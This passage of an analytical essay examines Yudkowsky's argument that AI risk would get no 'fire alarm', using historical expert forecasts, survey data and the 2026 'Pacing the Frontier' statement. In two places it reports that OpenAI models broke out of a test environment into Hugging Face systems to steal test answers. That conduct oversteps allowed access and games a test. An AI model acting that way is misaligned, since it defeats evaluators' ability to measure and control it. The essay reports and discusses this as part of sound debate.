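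Another reply to Aird was that a sound estimate does little good if the public hears only the word "remote". The commenter wrote that things would look very different if everyone knew that remarks like Andrew Ng's about overpopulation on Mars meant a 10% chance. Aird agreed that this was a failure of communication, but noted that it is easily fixed by asking for a number, as Rabi did.

Yudkowsky also wrote that in about 1940 Fermi said nuclear power was fifty years off, if it was possible at all. He admitted he had not kept the citation, and he was also quoting from memory in the 2013 post. Without a source, the claim should not count as evidence.

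### Wilbur Wright's fifty years

Aviation Quotations traces Wilbur Wright's fifty-year prediction to a speech he gave in Paris on 5 November 1908, when he accepted a gold medal from the Aéro Club de France. He said he had told his brother Orville in 1901 that men would not fly for fifty years, and joked that the shock of being so wrong had put him off prediction ever since. The speech is not the most reliable evidence of what he said in 1901, because he was telling a story against himself at a prize-giving seven years later.

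Aird argued that even if he did say it, it was one private remark in years of work and is weak evidence about the forecasts experts make in public. Aird is right, but a discouraged remark to a brother is the sort of "fifty years" estimate that Yudkowsky had in mind. It also shows how little such remarks can mean, since the brothers were flying two years later.

As examples of public statements, Yudkowsky linked to a list of quotations from famous people who had declared heavier-than-air flight impossible. Aird looked up the first and last quotations. The first seemed genuine, but for the last he found only other pages that repeated it without a source.

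### What Yudkowsky uses the nuclear story for

Yudkowsky has used the nuclear story to support several claims. In "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", written around 2006, he uses it to illustrate how an AI might make a huge jump in intelligence after passing a threshold. A chain reaction depends on its multiplication factor, k, the average number of further fissions each fission causes. One fission leads to kⁿ fissions in the nth generation, so the reaction dies out if k is below 1 and keeps growing if k is above 1.

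On 2 December 1942 Fermi's team was running a pile of uranium and graphite under the stands of a Chicago sports ground. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes how Fermi had a control rod pulled out another twelve inches. With k at 1.0006, the radioactivity doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, increasing by a factor of about 16,000. The pile proves that a small change can have an enormous effect in some physical systems, but the claim that intelligence has such a threshold needs its own evidence. This use of the story doesn't depend on experts being wrong, since Fermi predicted the jump.

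In the 2017 essay, Yudkowsky used Rutherford to show how experts judge the future by the difficulty of their present tools. Physicists in 1933 had to split atoms by laborious bombardment. Yudkowsky thought the heads of AI laboratories were making the same mistake as Rutherford. His account of Rutherford fits the *Times* report, in which Rutherford was reasoning from the proton accelerator. Yudkowsky also suggested that talk of atomic power made physicists feel unappreciated, but this is guesswork.

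*When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, another page in the book's supplement, draws a more hopeful moral. It uses Szilard to show that a person can sometimes know before everyone else that a technology is possible, and Fermi to show that even a great expert's first intuition is a poor guide. This is in some tension with the 2017 essay, in which hardly anyone foresees the technology. Yudkowsky responds by separating *whether* a technology will arrive from *when*. He has written that people did foresee nuclear weapons and aeroplanes, but not their dates. Szilard is an odd example for this argument, because he had stopped believing in his own idea by the end of 1938.

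The page also says that Fermi lost the argument over whether to publish. In Szilard's account, Fermi agreed to a delay because the majority wanted one. But after a French team under Frédéric Joliot published its own results, Fermi insisted that secrecy no longer made sense, and the head of the Columbia department decided to publish everything. Some people defend Fermi's initial doubts, for instance by arguing that the Earth had never blown up in a natural chain reaction. According to a footnote, such arguments point to a false conclusion, and equally plausible ones exist against any truth. But by that standard, it could never have been reasonable to give a 10% probability to something that later happened.

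Yudkowsky and Soares present Fermi's Chicago reactor as a success. He had no containment building, and school dropouts stacked the bricks, but nothing went wrong because he understood the process before he started it. He knew he had to stay well below the point, about 0.65% above k = 1, where a reactor explodes. They argue that nobody understands AI nearly as well. They concede that good theory can fail too, as in the Castle Bravo bomb test, which was three times as powerful as its designers expected. Their argument is about how to build dangerous things safely, and it would hold even if experts were excellent forecasters.

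### Secrecy and selection

Yudkowsky wrote that most of the world learned about atomic weapons from the headlines about Hiroshima. Aird objected that the bomb was a wartime secret, while AI research is mostly open, and that people in the British, German and Soviet programmes knew more than the public did. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, replied that AI research would probably be closed by the time it mattered most, so only insiders would have advance warning. Secrecy explains why the public was surprised in 1945, but not the doubts of early 1939, when physicists were still publishing freely.

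A bigger problem is that Ord and Yudkowsky did not pick their cases at random. Anyone who looks for expert blunders will find some, however good experts are.

If experts had dismissed 1,000 technologies as impossible or far off, and were right 99% of the time, they would have made about ten mistakes, and the chance of at least four would be about 99%. If they were right only half the time, the chance of at least four would be practically 100%. Finding four mistakes is therefore only 1.01 times as likely with the less accurate experts. Four dismissals drawn at random that all turned out wrong would be much stronger evidence that experts are unreliable, because the chance of that is one in 16 if they are right half the time and one in 100 million if they are right 99% of the time.

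The result depends heavily on the made-up figure of 1,000. With only 100 dismissals, experts who are right 99% of the time would have about a 2% chance of being wrong four or more times, and the same four cases would count strongly against them. Kokotajlo similarly argued that if there have been only about 100 technologies as important as nuclear weapons and aeroplanes, these two alone suggest at least a 2% chance that the next one will take nearly everyone by surprise. He also suggested a fairer sample, a set of inventions that AI Impacts had chosen because they broke sharply with earlier trends.

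However, Aird's four cases are not really separate, because three of them (Rutherford, Fermi and nuclear engineering in general) concern the same technology. The fourth is the Wrights.

### What is left of the argument

The cases do show that an eminent scientist's dismissal does not prove that a technology is impossible. Ord claimed little more than this. He thought such dismissals were reason to doubt that a technology would arrive, but not to stake everyone's lives on that doubt. An essay in UnHerd adds that the chemist Frederick Soddy had argued since 1909 that splitting atoms could release enormous energy, so a lay reader in 1933 should have been unsure whether to believe him or Rutherford, and somewhat frightened.

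Szilard thought that he and Fermi disagreed less about physics than about caution. Both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took that to mean playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard took it to mean assuming that one would happen and preparing for it. Better forecasts would not have settled this, since a person can accept Fermi's 10% estimate and still side with Szilard.

Rabi did that. His answer has limits, because some chances are too small to act on even when the outcome could be death, and Yudkowsky himself refuses to plan around odds of one in 10,000. But the median researcher in the 2016 survey put the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome from advanced AI at 5%, which is half of Fermi's figure and 500 times the odds Yudkowsky would ignore.

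## Whether the field changed its mind, and whether it was too late

The researchers surveyed in 2016 saw some danger in advanced AI but mostly continued their other work. Ten years later, more than a thousand employees of the companies building the most advanced AI publicly asked for the means to slow its development. By then, Yudkowsky had been saying for four years that researchers would not solve alignment in time.

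### What Yudkowsky has said since 2022

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced that his institute's new strategy was "death with dignity". The post was only ostensibly an April Fool's joke, as Kraus (2025) notes in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. Yudkowsky opened by saying it was obvious that "humanity isn't going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard". He then proposed a rule for choosing work. He measured dignity by the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival, so a project that doubles the odds earns one bit of dignity, even if it only moves them from one in a million to two in a million. The rule gives people who think the cause nearly hopeless a reason to keep doing sensible work instead of gambling on something desperate. He granted that enough bits would add up to survival, but told readers not to get their hopes up.

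In March 2023 an open letter, eventually signed by more than 30,000 people, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Yudkowsky did not sign it, and explained in TIME that it asked for too little. He wanted an indefinite worldwide halt, with governments tracking the sale of AI chips and willing to bomb a data centre that broke the agreement as a last resort. He wrote that AI had taken more than sixty years to reach that point, and that making superhuman AI safe could take at least half that long.

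*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky's book with Nate Soares, returns to the behaviour of researchers. Chapter 11, "An Alchemy, Not a Science", compares the laboratories' alignment plans to alchemy. Chapter 12 is titled "I Don't Want to Be Alarmist", and Yudkowsky likewise said in an interview for *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast* (Albergotti, 2025) that people have a long history of not wanting to sound alarmist. This extends his 2017 argument about looking foolish to people who are already worried.

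The book also cites catastrophic risks that people played down, such as leaded petrol and Chornobyl. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) countered with predicted catastrophes that never came, such as Malthus's population collapse and the Y2K computer bug, though the reviewer added that someone who repeatedly predicts doom can still be right. Neither list proves much, because each side picked its own cases.

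Yudkowsky does not think the field changed its mind too late for anything to help. His 2022 verdict was about alignment research, and he gave it before most of the change had happened. In August 2025, Bensinger, Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote in *The Problem* that a sufficiently aggressive policy response could still avert catastrophe. A year after the book came out, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) celebrated "still being alive and fighting" and called for "all hands on deck" in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*. He thinks the science will not be ready at the present pace and wants governments to change that pace.

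### The people who changed their minds

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for the work behind deep learning. When Hinton left Google in May 2023, he told the New York Times that he no longer thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more. Two months later Bengio told a US Senate subcommittee that human-level AI, once thought decades or even centuries away, might come within a few years or decades. He later wrote that he had known the arguments about risk for some time without taking them to heart, and that it is hard to accept that one's own work may do harm. LeCun did not change his mind. He puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at effectively zero, according to Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*.

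Hinton and Bengio changed their minds largely because of language models. Hinton was struck by a Google model that could explain why a joke was funny. In his 2017 essay, Yudkowsky supposed that an AI able to impress leading researchers in conversation would already be AGI. It counts against this step in his argument that two of the most eminent people in the field were persuaded before AGI arrived.

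Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, signed a one-sentence statement in May 2023 that put the risk of extinction from AI on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Bensinger and colleagues, who call the three the most cited living scientists in AI, also quote two of Hinton's estimates. He said that if he were advising governments, he would give a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within twenty years, but in April 2024 he said he actually thought the existential risk was more than 50%. He explained that he gave the lower figure because other people thought the risk was smaller. It is reasonable to defer to colleagues, but if everyone does it, the field will sound less worried than it is.

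The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* describes how people then started using AI for work, school and children's birthday parties and stopped talking about the end of the world.

In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to their test, as Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The same month, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which now has 1,386 signatories. They wrote that their companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing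 down, but did not ask for a slowdown. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signers he had talked to wanted the option of a pause, not a pause itself.

The signers include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, whose jobs are to make AI more capable. They are better evidence of a change of mind than Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, who also signed but had been writing about accidents in AI since 2016. A copy of the list made by akrolsmir (2026) on 28 July has 1,134 signatures, 267 of them (nearly a quarter) anonymous. Many people at these companies evidently still saw some risk in letting others know they were worried.

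In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the laboratories of "gambling with our lives". His post drew more than 110 million views on X, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed Coxon and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also put it at 10% or more, which he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano now saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. All three had worked on AI safety for years, so none of them is a convert, but they now feared trouble sooner and reached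 a larger audience.

### What the rest of the field thinks

Typical researchers have changed their minds less than the famous ones. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, half of the respondents gave a chance of 5% or more that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the same figure. The median in 2016 was also 5%, on a slightly different question. Forecasts of when AI would match people changed much more. Respondents in 2023 gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, thirteen years sooner than respondents had said a year earlier. For every *occupation* they said 2116, so the odd gap between tasks and occupations that Yudkowsky noticed in 2017 was still there. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, objected that the questions about extinction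 started from a doomer's perspective.

In summer 2024 a team at University College London avoided that problem by asking researchers in more than 90 countries an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" The team believes its survey, with over 4,000 respondents, is the largest of AI researchers so far (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026, *What are AI researchers worried about?*). Karanam analysed 3,718 people's answers to this question in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* Of these people, 3.4% named existential risk, fewer than the 5.1% who named hype. The share naming existential risk was about the same in universities as in companies.

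That is a small number, but the answers were spread across many concerns, and even the most common answer, malicious use, came from only 10.6%. Another 4% named alignment and control. Someone who gives extinction a 5% chance may still worry more about fraud or lost jobs, which are much more likely. Tech Brew (2025) notes that the survey predates reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The survey is good evidence that existential risk was not most researchers' main concern in 2024, but only weak evidence of what they think now.

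For a paper from January 2025, Field wrote to 1,090 people and surveyed 111, about two-thirds of them academics and only 18 from industry. He defined AGI as AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists. Of the respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 42% agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about. Since those figures add up to 119%, at least 19% must have agreed with both. Yudkowsky had attacked the second view in 2017, and many respondents still held it. It was more common among academics than among people in industry, though the industry respondents were slightly more likely to call the risks overstated. Field also found that 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence", or knew only the name. This is the argument that an AI with almost any goal will tend to seek things like resources and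 its own survival. It is close to the centre of Yudkowsky's case, so many of the people who reject that case may never have encountered it.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that by November 2026 more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. This looks like a large shift, though a person can want a slowdown for the sake of jobs or security without expecting extinction. After interviewing 25 researchers, Field (2026) wrote in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* that, of all the jobs they might automate, staff at the top laboratories worry most about automating their own.

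### The 2017 predictions against the record

In his essay, Yudkowsky predicted how things would look until shortly before AGI. Unless AGI is already here, none of these predictions has been fully tested, but nine years is long enough to assess them provisionally.

| Prediction in 2017 | Record by late 2026 | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| No sign will bring agreement that AGI is near | Many laboratory leaders think automated AI research is close; in early 2025, 42% of Field's respondents thought AGI too far off to worry about | Right about the field as a whole, less so about the laboratories |
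| People who voice alarm will still risk looking foolish | Chief scientists sign warnings under their own names, but others sign anonymously and outsiders still laugh | Half right |
| The date will stay murky | Forecasts run from 2027 to well into the next century, though researchers' median date has moved closer | Mostly right |

In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, Wennerberg (2026) describes asking the technology critic Paris Marx at a book talk why activists against extinction from AI and activists against data centres have so little to do with each other. The audience laughed at the question. Marx has called the apocalypse a "science fictional storyline" that hypes the AI companies' products.

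The forecasts are hard to compare because they give dates for different things. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning an AI that can match an employee of an AI laboratory. The 2023 survey asked when AI could do every task that people do, at lower cost. An AI could pass the first test decades before the second if robots stay clumsy or expensive. So some of the disagreement is only about words, but not all of it. Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher whom Wennerberg quotes, thinks there is perhaps a 20% chance that within a year AI will have killed or enslaved people or otherwise ended normal life. Anyone who thinks AGI is too far off to worry about must disagree with him.

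### The sceptics at their strongest

The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that intelligence is the ability to reach goals and does not supply the goals. People want power because natural selection favoured ancestors who wanted it, and nothing similar has shaped machines. He also thinks that knowledge comes from testing ideas against the world, which takes time however fast a machine can think. This second argument is the better one, since the need for testing would slow an intelligence explosion even if the AI had terrible goals. The first has held up less well, because OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face when it helped them pass a test, though nobody had given them a desire to break in.

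In a 2025 essay, the computer scientist Cal Newport accused Yudkowsky of a "philosopher's fallacy": thinking for so long about what superintelligence would do that one forgets to ask whether it is coming. Newport saw no good reason to expect language models to write AI programs far better than the ones people write. This is a fair criticism of how the argument usually goes, but it looks worse as a forecast than it did. Conitzer (2026) writes in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that AI designing better AI was an abstract, futuristic idea "until recently", and that today's systems make it plausible.

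Sceptics can also point to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which found that current systems are not capable of making humanity lose control, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes. The same article quotes the complaint that people who put a number on the risk are giving "their gut feeling". That is true of most of the numbers, including low ones such as LeCun's estimate of zero.

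### Was 2026 a fire alarm?

An alarm in Yudkowsky's sense has to create common knowledge. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave nearly that reason for signing *Pacing the Frontier*, saying that the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". But acknowledging a possible need for such mechanisms falls far short of acting on the danger.

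The public has gone further than the signers. In five national polls in 2026, 55% to 77% of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down (Hendrix, 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*). Governments have not followed. President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI, wins", and the US Treasury replied that America can't pause because China won't (Axios, 2026, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*). China called the proposal a "Cold War tactic" (TechRadar, *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*).

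The smoke-filled room analogy leaves out competition. A student who leaves a burning building is better off whatever the others do, so the main obstacle is embarrassment, which an alarm removes. But a company that slows down alone may lose to its rivals. If each company would slow down once it was sure the others would too, common knowledge and some way of checking would be nearly enough. If each would rather keep racing even after the others had stopped, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and an alarm won't change anything unless someone can enforce a deal. The signers wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down by itself, which is consistent with both possibilities.

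There was no fire alarm in Yudkowsky's sense in 2026. The change looks more like Katja Grace's account, in which each person who speaks up makes it easier for the next. Yudkowsky was right that no single event would settle the matter, but he put too much of the blame on people's fear of looking silly, since the race continued even after many powerful people had said they were frightened.

### Would an earlier start have helped?

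Yudkowsky estimated that making superhuman AI safe would take at least thirty years. Work begun in 2017 would therefore end in 2047 at the earliest. To finish by 2027, the field would have had to start by 1997, before his institute existed. If his figure is right, the dismissals of 2009 to 2017 wasted time, but the field would not have been ready by 2027 even without them, unless a much larger field could have done the work much faster.

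Scott Aaronson doubts that most of that time was usable. In a 2022 lecture, given while he was working on safety at OpenAI, he argued that researchers need either experiments or a mathematical theory to find out when they are wrong, and that AI safety had neither for most of its history. Language models gave researchers something to experiment on. At OpenAI, Aaronson worked on a way to hide a statistical watermark in AI-written text, a problem researchers would have had little reason to study in 2005.

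The institute's record supports Aaronson's view. At the end of 2020 Soares, who then ran it, wrote that the main line of research it had begun in 2017 had largely failed, meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their focus. The institute's researchers had taken the essay's advice before it was published. But they were a handful of people working partly in secret, so their results are weak evidence of what a whole field might have done.

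In 2017 Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots and Atari players by having people choose which of two short clips looked better. Five years later OpenAI used the same basic method to make ChatGPT follow instructions. Yudkowsky thinks such training only shapes how an AI behaves on the surface, and he may be right, but this work on toy systems did carry over to real ones. Aaronson's argument is therefore a much better excuse for the neglect of the 1990s and 2000s than for neglect after 2012, when neural networks had begun to work and there was something to test.

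The best argument for an earlier start rests on work that has little to do with algorithms. The July signers said that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to slow AI down on purpose. Conitzer argues that there are not even clear frameworks for thinking about where self-improving AI would lead, sixty-one years after I. J. Good described it. Lawyers, diplomats and game theorists could have begun work on both the tools and the frameworks without knowing how an AGI would work internally. Agreements between rival states also take years, even when every side wants them.

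An earlier alarm could also have backfired. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to speed up AGI, by getting many people interested in it, helping DeepMind raise money and influencing the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was partly teasing, and he had a company to defend. But some of the people who listened to the early warnings did go on to try to build AGI, and a larger audience in 2005 might have done the same.
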